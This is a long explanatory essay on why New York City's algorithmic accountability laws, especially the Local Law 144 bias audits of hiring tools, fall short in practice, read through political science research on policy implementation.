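# Why algorithmic accountability laws underdeliver in practice, and what frontier AI oversight can learn from them

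## What algorithmic accountability laws require and how their delivery is judged

Algorithmic accountability laws cover software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, which building an inspector visits first, or which family a child welfare office looks at again. Each law creates an accountability mandate, a legal duty for a private company or public body to disclose the software, to assess or audit it, or to let someone else do so. Usually the duty is to produce information, and the organisation may keep using the software as long as it lists it, tests it or tells people about it.

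New York City has the longest record with these laws in the United States. In 2017 it became the first US jurisdiction to create a task force on government use of algorithms. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), people expected a lot from it because the city has one of the largest municipal budgets in the world and some of the largest agencies, so it looked like an ideal place to test ideas that had mostly been confined to academic papers. The city council has since passed three more measures, but much of what they ordered has not happened. The difference between what a law orders and what agencies and companies then do is the implementation gap.

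### Why lawmakers chose disclosure and audits

City agencies were already using software to guide many decisions when the council took up the subject. Gizmodo, covering the launch of the task force, noted that the Fire Department used algorithms to decide which buildings to inspect, that a matching system helped assign pupils to public schools, and that the police relied on facial recognition. The most criticised example came from child welfare. According to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, the Administration for Children's Services uses a tool to identify children at higher risk of violence, and its inputs include neighbourhood and family size, both of which track how well off a family is. A poor family could therefore get a higher score even if nobody decided that poverty should count against it.

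The family could not find out. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, told the task force that many of these systems were "black boxes" to both the public and the officials using them. It said vendors often made this worse by claiming the workings were proprietary, usually without evidence that an inspection would hurt them commercially.

Job applicants are in much the same position. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether a person or a program does the screening. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's Q&A for employers, reminds them that federal, state and city laws all prohibit it. But an applicant can hardly bring a claim over a score she does not know exists, and the employer or its vendor holds the figures that would support her claim. Disclosure and audits are meant to supply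 this missing information. They also spare the legislature the harder job of defining a fair algorithm and forbidding the rest.

How much to disclose was disputed from the start. The first New York bill would have made agencies publish their systems' source code. According to Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, the mayor's administration objected that publication would cause trouble with vendors' contracts, and the council replaced the requirement with a task force. None of the city's later measures requires agencies to publish source code.

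Cities took on algorithmic accountability partly because higher levels of government had not. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes states and municipalities as working out their own approaches without broad national legislation.

### New York City's four measures

| Measure | Dates | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 49 of 2018 | Passed 11 December 2017; law from January 2018 | The mayor convenes a task force, which recommends how to govern the city's automated decision systems |
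| Local Law 144 of 2021 | Passed 10 November 2021; in effect 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 | Employers get a yearly bias audit of hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary and notify candidates |
| Local Law 35 of 2022 | Passed 15 December 2021; law from January 2022 | City agencies report every year on the algorithmic tools they use |
| GUARD Act (Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025) | Passed 25 November 2025; office due by June 2026 | The city sets up an office to assess agencies' tools, set standards and handle complaints |

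The New York City Council's *Local Law 49 of 2018* (2018) gave the mayor 120 days to convene a task force and gave the task force 18 months to report its recommendations, but it did not require anyone to follow them. The report had to cover, among other things, which automated decision systems (ADS, the law's term for software that makes or helps make decisions) deserved scrutiny, how a person could get an explanation of a decision, how to test whether a system disproportionately affected some groups, and what to do for people it had harmed.

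Two measures with real duties followed late in 2021, about five weeks apart. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), roughly a program whose score or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a new violation.

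The New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* (2022) applies to the city's own agencies. By 31 December each agency must report every algorithmic tool it used at least once in the prior calendar year, and by 31 March a central office must compile the entries for the mayor and the speaker of the council. An entry covers the tool's name and purpose, its input data, how the agency uses the result, the vendor's role and the date the agency began using the tool. It has no field for accuracy or for differences between groups, so an agency can complete it without reporting whether the tool works.

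Mayors neither signed nor vetoed any of these three laws, which took effect by default.

The GUARD Act (for Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure), a package of three bills, is the first of the city's measures to create a standing oversight body, a public office that checks whether others meet their duties. According to City & State, Mayor Bill de Blasio had created a smaller post, the algorithms management and policy officer, at the task force's suggestion, but his successor Eric Adams cut it in 2022 and moved its work to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. The main bill, as summarized in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), gives the new Office of Algorithmic Accountability a longer list of tasks: assessing the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, taking complaints and questions from the public, carrying out corrective action and reporting its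 results to the council and the mayor. The council approved that bill by 48 votes to none. According to the New York City Council, the two companion bills require the office to set basic standards for agencies that buy, build or use AI affecting the public, and to publish a list of the systems it has assessed.

Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member who sponsored two of the bills, argued at the time that "without real staff, oversight becomes a slogan". The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July 2026, a month after the deadline, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed. City Hall replied that the work was moving ahead, but had announced nothing more by the end of August. Rashida Richardson, who edited the critical 2019 account of the task force, now advises the administration on technology.

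### Who has to act

Passing a law of this kind starts a chain, and Local Law 144 has the longest one.

The legislature first writes the law in broad terms. The council defined a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that tests for disparate impact, using the categories in which employers already report their workforce to the federal government, but it gave no formula for the test.

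The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to turn that requirement into something an auditor can calculate. Under its rules, an auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects or scores people in each sex and race group, and the impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the rate of the group that fares best. The department set no standard for statistical significance or for the test data that an auditor may use when there is too little real data.

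An enforcing agency then has to find violations and act on them. Here the agency is the same department, which takes complaints through 311, the city's general service line. The department handles only complaints about missing audits and missing notices. If a candidate claims that the tool discriminated against her, the department passes her claim to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law regulates employers, and the other three measures regulate city agencies. The employer is solely responsible for the audit, even if it bought the tool off the shelf and knows little about how it works.

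The software vendor does know, but the law does not require it to have its product audited. The vendor may commission an audit for its customers to rely on.

The auditor must be independent, so it cannot work for the employer or the vendor, hold a material financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The department keeps no list of approved auditors.

A candidate who gets a notice can ask for an alternative selection process or an accommodation, and can complain if something looks wrong. The department's guidance says a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, but a candidate may have no way of knowing these if the employer has posted nothing.

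The chain is shorter for city agencies. Under Local Law 35, each agency reports the tools it uses, and the Office of Technology and Innovation compiles the reports. No auditor takes part, and the people the tools affect receive no notice.

### Three standards of delivery

Whether one of these laws has underdelivered depends on what one measures, and people who disagree about New York's record are often measuring different things.

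The easiest standard to apply is outputs, meaning whether the required documents appeared. New York City does fairly well by this standard. De Blasio announced the task force on 16 May 2018, according to the NYC Office of the Mayor's *Mayor de Blasio Announces First-in-Nation Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Systems* (2018). The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) produced its report 18 months later, in November 2019, with the chapter of recommendations that the law required. The city also publishes annual reports on agencies' tools. In the fourth, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35* (2026), a record number of agencies disclosed a record number of tools. This standard doesn't measure how informative the documents are, though. The New York Civil Liberties Union, or NYCLU (2020), complained to the council that the task force's report offered little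 information on how the city actually used these systems.

Compliance is a stricter standard, met only when everyone the law covers has done what it requires. Measuring it requires knowing how many had the duty as well as how many performed it. A record number of listed tools, for example, could be nearly all the tools that should be listed or only half of them. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits the city from outside, concluded in 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to self-report.

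The total is even harder to determine for private employers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, but an employer with no report may be breaking Local Law 144 or may not use a tool the law covers. The city's own checks have not resolved this uncertainty. In December 2025 the comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

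A law can also be judged by its outcomes, which here means whether decisions about people became fairer. This is presumably what the council wanted, but a law can do well on outputs, and even on compliance, without improving outcomes. Suppose that an employer's screening tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 400 of the men and 200 of the women on to an interview. The rates are 40% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The employer posts the figures, sends its notices, and orders another audit a year later, with the same result. It has produced every document and obeyed every provision of Local Law 144, but women are still half as likely as men to get an interview. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states in its guidance that the law does not require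 any specific action in response to an audit's findings.

The audit might still do some good if a rejected candidate used the published ratio in a discrimination claim, or if the employer found the number embarrassing and changed the tool. But Local Law 144 doesn't require either of them to act. An employer might also drop its tool to avoid the audit. It would then post nothing, so outsiders couldn't tell it apart from an employer that ignores the law, and whether its applicants were better off would depend on how fairly people screened them instead.

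Nearly all the evidence on New York's laws concerns outputs and compliance, which are easier to check than outcomes. Anyone can look for a document on a website, and a state auditor can ask an agency for its files. To measure outcomes, a researcher would need hiring records from before and after the law, and from comparable employers the law didn't cover, but companies hold those records privately. The published audit summaries are a poor substitute because each covers a single tool at a single time, sometimes with data pooled from several employers, and none can show what the same employers would have done without the law. So when critics write that these laws underdeliver, they mostly mean that documents are missing or that companies and agencies have not complied. Almost nobody has been able to test whether full compliance would have made hiring or public services fairer.

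## What implementation research says about why laws fall short

Political science research on why laws fall short in practice grew in the United States in the early 1970s, partly out of disappointment with the Great Society, the federal social programmes of the 1960s. It has since produced several explanations. Each implies a different weak spot in an algorithm audit law and a different remedy, and some of the remedies would undo one another.

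### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, announced that $23 million of public works in Oakland, California, would create 3,000 jobs. It wanted the jobs to go to the long-term unemployed, most of whom were from racial minorities. Under one project, the Port of Oakland would use federal money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, which was expected to hire local people.

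Pressman and Wildavsky describe what happened next in *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973). World Airways refused any contract that would let the EDA reclaim its money if the hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port asked the EDA to cover a cost overrun of nearly $5 million. The EDA used the request to press for stronger hiring promises, then rejected it early in 1969. A training scheme needed approval from the airline, the EDA, two other federal departments and a state agency. One of the federal departments vetoed it after nearly two years of talks. The architects did not get their contracts for the hangar until mid-1971. The programme created fewer than 100 jobs, and few went to the people it was supposed to help.

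O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland* that the programme had funding, seemed to have local officials' support and met little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed its failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": many parties had to agree, and then keep agreeing while costs and plans changed.

Oakland's mayor disputed that the programme had failed. He wrote to the *New York Times* that a terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, put the spending at more than $26 million across 53 projects by the end of 1972, but could not settle the argument about jobs because the regular employment figures covered five counties and did not separate out Oakland. The delays are well documented, but the outcome of even the field's most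 famous failure is hard to measure.

### The arithmetic of decision points

A decision point is a step at which some person or body must act or agree before a law can take effect. If a programme needs a favourable answer at each of n decision points, and each answer has the same independent probability p of being favourable, the programme's chance of success is p^n. With ten decision points and p at 0.9, that is about 0.35, so a programme that nearly everyone supports will probably fail. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements in Oakland. Even if each had a 99% chance, the chance of securing all 70 would be 0.99^70, or about 0.49.

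In 1982 the political scientist Elinor Bowen objected that the formula gives each party one isolated decision, whereas people who want a programme to succeed ask again after a refusal. If every refused request gets a second hearing with the same 0.9 chance, the chance of at least one yes is 0.99 (1 − 0.1²), and the chance of getting through ten decision points rises from 0.35 to about 0.90. Supporters also bundle requests, and ten approvals packed into two deals, each with a 0.9 chance, give an overall chance of 0.81. Early agreement can also start a bandwagon. If the first three parties each agree with probability 0.9 and the other seven, seeing this, each agree with probability 0.99, the overall chance is about 0.68. Supporters can also give up part of the programme so that it needs fewer approvals.

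These numbers are much more encouraging, but a second request helps only if the first refusal was partly a matter of chance. An official who refused because a form was incomplete may well agree next month, but one who refused because the plan threatens her budget probably won't. Repeated requests also take time and need someone whose job is to make them.

Fairly strong evidence still supports the weaker claim that extra decision points make a law slower and more fragile, especially where one party can refuse for good. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, describes California's coastal commissions, which protected scenic views much more successfully than they opened beaches to the public. They had all the legal authority they needed to protect a view, but opening a beach took the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. The stronger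 claim, that more links in the chain mean less faithful implementation, has had little direct testing. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, found that policymakers still commonly held this view, although researchers had hardly investigated it since Bowen's critique.

An employer that wants to comply with Local Law 144 also depends on a series of decisions. Its lawyers must conclude that the tool counts, the vendor must supply information, an auditor must take the job, and managers must pay for the audit and then agree to publish the result. If each of these five steps has an independent 0.9 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.59. Bowen's tactics would raise that chance, but only if the employer wants the audit enough to keep asking after a refusal, and an employer that would rather not publish can stop at the first one.

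### Discretion on the front line

Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", which he developed from the early 1970s and set out in a 1980 book, starts with the teachers, police officers and welfare workers who deal with the public. They have more cases than they have time for and rules that don't fit every case, so they develop routines for deciding whom to help first and what to let pass, and these routines become the policy that citizens experience.

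Dunlop (2020), in *Implementation Failures as Learning Pathologies*, describes how "rules in form", which come from the top and anyone can read, become "rules in use", which outsiders may not be able to see. The same distinction appears in an example from Fowler (2023), in *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous World*, where the speed limit is 45 miles per hour but the police seldom stop anyone below 50, so drivers come to treat 50 as the limit.

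Front-line workers may depart from the rules because they are overworked, because they disagree with them, or because their tools are useless in practice. Dunlop cites a Scottish scheme to warn family doctors when the police judged a patient to be at high risk of domestic abuse. Everyone understood its purpose, but the recording system was too complex and the protocol too hard to read, so the scheme never came into use. Tighter control from above doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since officials who work to targets often learn to meet them in ways that help nobody.

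The front line of an audit law includes the inspector who decides which complaints to spend time on and the agency employee who decides whether a spreadsheet with a formula belongs on the city's list of algorithmic tools. Lipsky wrote about public servants, but his account can also extend to people outside government, such as the recruiter who decides how much weight to give a score. On this view, the law will fail unevenly, through hundreds of small decisions that no legislator sees. More staff, training, and forms that take account of how people work should help more than additional rules.

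### Vague laws and contested laws

Whether tighter rules help may depend on the law. In *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature*, Matland (1995) tried to reconcile researchers who start from the statute with those who start from the people who carry it out, and argued that each group was right about a different kind of policy. He sorted policies by ambiguity (how unclear their goals or methods are) and conflict (how far the parties disagree about them), which gives four kinds of implementation.

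| Kind | Ambiguity | Conflict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | A central authority with enough information and resources gives orders, and results are much the same everywhere |
| Political | Low | High | The parties know what the law requires but some resist, so the outcome depends on who has more power |
| Experimental | High | Low | People are willing but unsure what to do, so results depend on who takes part and vary from place to place |
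| Symbolic | High | High | Parties fight over what a vague law means, and the strength of local coalitions decides |

The vagueness is often deliberate. Fowler notes that lawmakers need compromises and tend to leave controversial points undefined, which leaves the dispute to whoever must apply the law. In *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail*, Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016) apply Matland's scheme to Greek higher education policy, separating laws whose outcomes depend on political power from those whose outcomes depend on local coalitions.

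Local Law 144 began in the symbolic box because the council had left the audit formula open, and employers and vendors had obvious reasons to want a narrow reading. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection later supplied a formula, which moved the calculation towards the political box. Auditors now know what to compute, but employers that dislike the result still have to be compelled to publish it. Other terms remain vague, including how much a tool must influence a decision before the law applies, and those parts of the law are still in the symbolic box.

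City agencies' duty to list their own tools probably belongs in the experimental box of Matland's table. Few officials object to a list on principle, but they may differ about what goes on it, so some agencies are likely to submit long entries and others almost nothing. These placements take some judgement, because the table doesn't fix how much disagreement counts as high. They still suggest that no single cause explains the whole record, since one law can need penalties for one duty and patient trial and error for another.

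### Conditions for success

Daniel Mazmanian and Paul Sabatier asked what a law would need in order to work. By 1980 they had reduced a long list of variables to six conditions:

- clear and consistent objectives
- an adequate causal theory, meaning a sound idea of how the required actions will bring about the result, and enough authority to act on it
- a legal structure that encourages compliance, with few veto points, real sanctions and a sympathetic agency in charge
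- committed and skilful officials
- continuing support from interest groups, legislators and executives
- no social or economic change that badly undermines the support or the causal theory

Lawmakers can address the first three when they draft the statute, but the rest depend largely on what happens afterwards. Sabatier later reviewed how the list had fared in 24 cases, from school desegregation to French coastal planning. He admitted that he was partly reviewing his own work, though he and Mazmanian had chosen only seven of the cases. Support from the implementing agency was probably the most consistently important condition. The two most successful cases, the California coastal commissions in their early years and Britain's Open University, were also the best designed.

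Sabatier called his emphasis on clear objectives "a mistake", because hardly any programme had clear and consistent ones, even after a decade. Most had several objectives that partly conflicted, and a programme could still do acceptably well on each. Vague goals alone don't make a law fail if a capable agency wants it to work, which matters for algorithm laws because critics often begin with their vague wording.

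The causal theory is a more serious problem for Local Law 144. American air pollution authorities were better at cutting emissions from cars than at getting people to drive less, because they understood and controlled more of what determined emissions. An audit law affects hiring only indirectly. It depends on employers changing a tool after seeing a bad ratio, or on candidates, courts or the press making them change it, and the city controls none of these reactions.

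Sabatier also warned against judging too early. Most studies followed a programme for four to six years, and he preferred ten to twenty. Early evaluations of US federal aid for disadvantaged schoolchildren found serious defects. The programme's supporters used those findings to strengthen the law, so after a decade it looked much better. New York has enforced Local Law 144 only since July 2023, and the design problems found in its early record may still be repaired.

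### When the regulated define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's work is a reason for less optimism, because it describes how a law can appear to improve while its effect on practice stays small. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper response. Over time, judges came to accept these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without looking closely at whether they worked.

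In this way the organisations under regulation helped to decide what the law meant. Edelman called the result symbolic compliance when the visible forms were in place but the practice they were supposed to change was not. It needs no bad faith. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in the grievance procedure she runs, and some procedures do help. (Matland's "symbolic implementation" is a different idea, about fights over vague laws.)

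Bias audits could easily follow the same pattern. Vendors and auditors would settle on a standard report, employers would buy it every year, and regulators would accept it as proof that employers had dealt with bias. The warning sign would be a rising number of audits with no change in the tools or in who gets hired. It isn't clear that New York has reached this point, since the student investigators found no audit report from most of the employers they checked. But a city that fixes only the missing reports could end up with the problem Edelman described.

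### Where the predictions conflict

| Explanation | Where an audit law is likely to fail | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points | Where an employer needs data or consent from others | Combine or remove approvals, and oblige vendors to help |
| Front-line discretion | In the routines of busy inspectors and agency staff | Staff, training and usable forms |
| Ambiguity and conflict | In uneven practice where terms are vague, and in refusal where a clear duty is unwelcome | Trial and error for the first, penalties for the second |
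| Six conditions | In an unsupportive agency, or in the step from an audit to fairer hiring | A committed agency, sanctions and a duty to act on results |
| Symbolic compliance | After the documents appear | Check changes in practice as well as paperwork |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether clearer rules help. They make a missing audit easier to spot and leave an unwilling employer fewer excuses, but they also limit what a good auditor can do. Local Law 144's formula compares sex and race groups, so an auditor who suspects that a tool treats disabled applicants badly can comply fully without investigating. Edelman's work also raises the concern that companies can easily satisfy a precise checklist on paper, though a vague standard gives them more room to define compliance themselves.

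A reasonable compromise is for the law to state strictly whether an audit is required, who must publish it and by when, because an unwilling employer will exploit any doubt on those points. The law can give the auditor more freedom over what to examine, as long as somebody competent reads the result. This needs a better-staffed regulator than a pure checklist does, which is probably why checklists are popular.

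Approvals create a similar conflict. Cutting decision points makes a law faster to carry out, but independent audits and reviews before an agency starts using a tool are also decision points. Removing them would make the law more likely to run smoothly, but would also defeat much of its purpose. Better candidates for cutting are steps that add delay without adding a check, such as many employers separately asking one vendor for the same information.

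Creating a new agency also has mixed effects. Mazmanian and Sabatier recommended it as a way to get sympathetic officials, and it proved possible in six of the cases they reviewed. But a new agency needs a budget, staff and a director before it can act, which adds decision points at the start. New York has so far seen only the delay, because its Office of Algorithmic Accountability is overdue.

### What recurs when public bodies adopt AI safeguards

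Most of these theories come from research on schools, welfare offices and public works. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer test. It reviews how public bodies have tried to make their use of AI fair, transparent and accountable. The researchers began with 1,301 documents and kept 21 empirical studies, nine of them Scandinavian. They extracted 75 measures from these studies, such as audits, training courses, ethics boards and tools that explain a system's output. They recorded the setting for each measure, the response it prompted and the result.

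The same measure often worked in one place and failed in another. Across all the measures, greater transparency was the most common intended result, with 26 instances, and failure of accountability was the most common unintended one, with 28. Public bodies apparently found it easier to disclose information about a system than to hold anyone accountable for it.

Audits came up only four times, in three of the studies, so the evidence on them is thin. Where regulation was strong and the organisation had the capacity to follow up, audits supported accountability and fairness, though they also added burdens or let organisations shift responsibility outwards. In a fragmented organisation, the audit became symbolic, letting outsiders see more without making anyone more accountable. Impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects, also had mixed results. They improved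 transparency and privacy during design, but became less effective once systems were in use, as staff put documentation ahead of action. This is close to what one would expect from Edelman's work, and Gagua and colleagues connect it to "decoupling", an older term in sociology for keeping formal structures mainly because they look legitimate.

The most common factor was the workforce's ability to understand and use the safeguards, which the researchers recorded 33 times. The division of roles came next, with 23. Both fit Lipsky's account and Mazmanian and Sabatier's stress on capable officials. But training had mixed results. It helped some staff interpret a system's output, while others came to rely on the system more and question it less. Several ethics boards gave people a place to deliberate but had no power to make anyone follow their advice.

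The review can't be used to rank the theories. It has no category for the number of approvals a measure needed, so it doesn't test the argument about decision points. The researchers also had to infer many causes because the original studies seldom reported them. And public bodies differ from the private employers under Local Law 144, which have more to lose commercially from a bad result.

Lipsky's picture seems to need one important change when software makes or shapes a decision, because much of the discretion then moves from the caseworker to the developers, who choose the data and set the parameters. Gagua and colleagues call this "code-level bureaucracy". In several of the studies, developers also defined the audits and impact assessments of their own systems, while people who knew the service had little say. Developers often took on this role because nobody else understood the system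 well enough. Training the caseworkers won't fix this if the choices that matter were made before they received the software. A regulator would have to oversee the developers too, and employ people who can question their technical choices.

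## Deciding which systems a law covers

The first version of Local Law 144, a bill the New York City Council took up in early 2020, put its main duty on developers. Anyone selling a hiring tool in the city would have needed a bias audit from the past year and would have owed buyers a free audit every year after that. By the time the council voted in November 2021, it had moved the duty to employers, shortened the list of protected groups, and made the law's coverage depend on how much an employer relies on the tool.

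### From the bill to the statute

The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) quotes the original definition in New York City's hiring bill. The definition covered any system "whose function is governed by statistical theory", such as linear regression, decision trees and neural networks, if the system automatically filtered candidates to establish preferred ones. The audit had to test the tool against the city's whole anti-discrimination code, which covers characteristics such as age, disability, sexual orientation and citizenship status as well as race and gender.

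Civil rights groups thought this was too narrow. In *Oversight and Regulation of Automated Decision Systems*, Schwarz (2020) told the council on behalf of the NYCLU that a law about sales would miss tools employers already had or built themselves, as Amazon had done. He also wanted the law to cover software that rejects or rates people, as well as software that picks out preferred candidates. Twelve groups made a similar complaint in a joint letter, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Int. 1894-2020* (2020), and suggested covering any software, system or process that aims to "automate, aid, or replace" human decisions about employment.

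The New York City Council accepted the point about sales. Its final text, *Int. No. 1894-A*, regulates the use of a tool, so it covers software that an employer wrote itself or bought years ago. It defines an automated employment decision tool as a "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must also issue a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The groups had asked for "aid" rather than "substantially assist".

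The original bill covered any term, condition or privilege of employment, but the statute covers only screening for hiring and promotion. Labour groups had warned that these tools also affect wages, work schedules and dismissals. In the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, they asked for a moratorium instead of an audit.

The council also narrowed the list of protected groups. The audit now has to test only the categories in employers' federal workforce reports, which are sex, race and ethnicity. The council dropped age, disability and the other categories before the city's consumer department began writing its rule. Twenty organisations had urged it to protect disabled applicants. Their submission, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Amendments to Int. No. 1894* (2021), put the employment rate of disabled people at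 about 34%, against 79% for others.

### The three cases in the city's rule

The department then had to decide what "substantially assist or replace" means. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test in three cases:

- the employer relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else
- the output is one of several criteria and has more weight than any other
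- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

The department gave auditors an example of each in New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). In the first, résumé software alone decides who gets an interview. In the second, the software and a human reviewer both score applicants, and the software's score counts for more. In the third, people choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

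The first draft, of September 2022, already included all three cases, but one was worded more broadly. Gibson Dunn's *New York City Proposes Rules to Clarify Upcoming Artificial Intelligence Law* quotes the earlier wording, which covered output that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The second draft, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), omits "or modify". Suppose an interviewer gives an applicant 8 out of 10, then lowers the rating to 6 after seeing a poor software score. The software's output has modified the interviewer's conclusion, and the applicant may have lost the job as a result, but it is hard to say that the output overruled the interviewer.

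The rule also limits which techniques count. The software must make a prediction or classification, and a computer must at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one matters. The second draft also required the developer to refine the model with cross-validation (repeated tests on data held back from the fitting) or with separate training and testing data. The department dropped that requirement from the final rule "to expand its scope", but the deletion of "or modify", which narrowed the scope, probably matters more in practice.

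The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers that the law does not apply when they use software to search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. Bias can enter at this stage too, by keeping people from hearing about a job, and those people will not appear in the figures for its applicants. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020) describes an experiment with simulated web users who differed only in their stated gender. Google showed ads for a career coaching service for high-paying executive jobs 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women.

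### How the weighting test works

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a software résumé score and an interview, weighted 40% and 60%. The employer needs no audit, because the score is not the only factor, is not used to overrule anyone, and counts for less than the interview. Now suppose the employer reduces the interview to 35% and adds a written exercise worth 25%. The score still counts for 40%, but the employer now needs an audit because no other criterion counts for as much.

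| Weight of the software score | Other criteria | Does the weighting case apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Interview 60% | No |
| 40% | Interview 35%, exercise 25% | Yes |
| 50% | Interview 50% | No, because a tie is not "more than any other" |
| 20% | Five others at 16% each | Yes |

If a law covers a score only when it outweighs every other criterion, a score worth half the decision can be exempt while one worth a fifth is covered, because the heaviest of n criteria can weigh barely more than 1/n. An employer could also avoid the audit duty by merging its interview and written exercise into a single "assessment" worth 60%, even though every applicant would get the same total as before.

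The stated weight also may not show how much the software affects the decision. Suppose that under the 40/60 formula, Ana has a résumé score of 90 and an interview score of 70, and Ben has 50 and 80. Ana's total is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78, and Ben's is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The interviewer preferred Ben, but Ana wins because their résumé scores differ by 40 points and their interview scores by only 10. The rule does not specify whether employers should go by the formula or its effect, or what they should do if their recruiters have no formula.

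Coverage also depends on whether every applicant reaches the interview. If software ranks 500 applicants and recruiters read only the top 30 résumés, the other 470 get no human judgement that could outweigh the score. In *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023), the lawyer K.C. Halm says this is arguably a decision based solely on the software, which would bring the tool back under the law. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, says recruiters often won't review all of the lowest-ranked applications, though employers insist they don't trust the scores blindly. The rule sets no number of discarded applications at which the duty begins.

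The employer settles these questions alone and does not have to tell the city that it uses a tool or why it considers itself exempt. At its roundtable the department advised employers to keep records of every electronic tool they use and how they use it, but only as a "compliance tip". *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers can use the same model from the same vendor and disagree about whether the law applies. A jobseeker has no formal way to challenge either conclusion. A missing audit report therefore proves little about whether an employer is complying with the law.

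Some employers seem to have used this freedom. Paul White, who audits workforce practices, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients put their audits aside after the final rule because they thought people had enough say in the decision. Lawyers reported the same reasoning from other companies, and Gibson Dunn (2023) read the rule as apparently permitting it. This evidence is second-hand, from advisers, and includes no count of the employers involved. The weighting test had been in the drafts since September 2022, so White's clients may have been waiting for a final text more than reacting to a change.

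### Who argued for which wording

Groves and colleagues examined the 46 comments submitted in the last round of rulemaking, in January 2023. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three employment platforms. Few labour unions commented, and few comments discussed how the details of the rules would affect jobseekers.

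Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad and burdensome, while civil society groups feared that companies would evade it. Many of those groups wanted the "substantially assist" test removed, because an employer could use it to declare itself exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and it stayed. The department could hardly have deleted words the council had enacted, but it could have defined them more broadly.

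The researchers also interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Several auditors complained that the scope was too open to interpretation. One described a "first hurdle" where clients asked whether an audit was worth the money. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The interviews support the claim about lobbying, but the January comments can't explain the three cases, because those were already in the draft four months earlier. The comments show what each side wanted, and some of the researchers had commented on the civil society side. The 17 interviews also can't establish what "most companies" thought, since nobody knows how many New York employers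 use such software.

### When a definition takes in spreadsheets

A definition can also be too broad. A shop owner who types eight applicants into a spreadsheet and sorts them by experience has used software to aid a hiring decision. Under the wording that the 12 groups proposed, she would need an independent audit every year, even though percentages based on eight people would mean very little. An agency that had to police every spreadsheet would have less time for the software that screens thousands of applicants, and employers might stop taking the law seriously. The city's 2018 task force had already argued over how to define an automated decision system.

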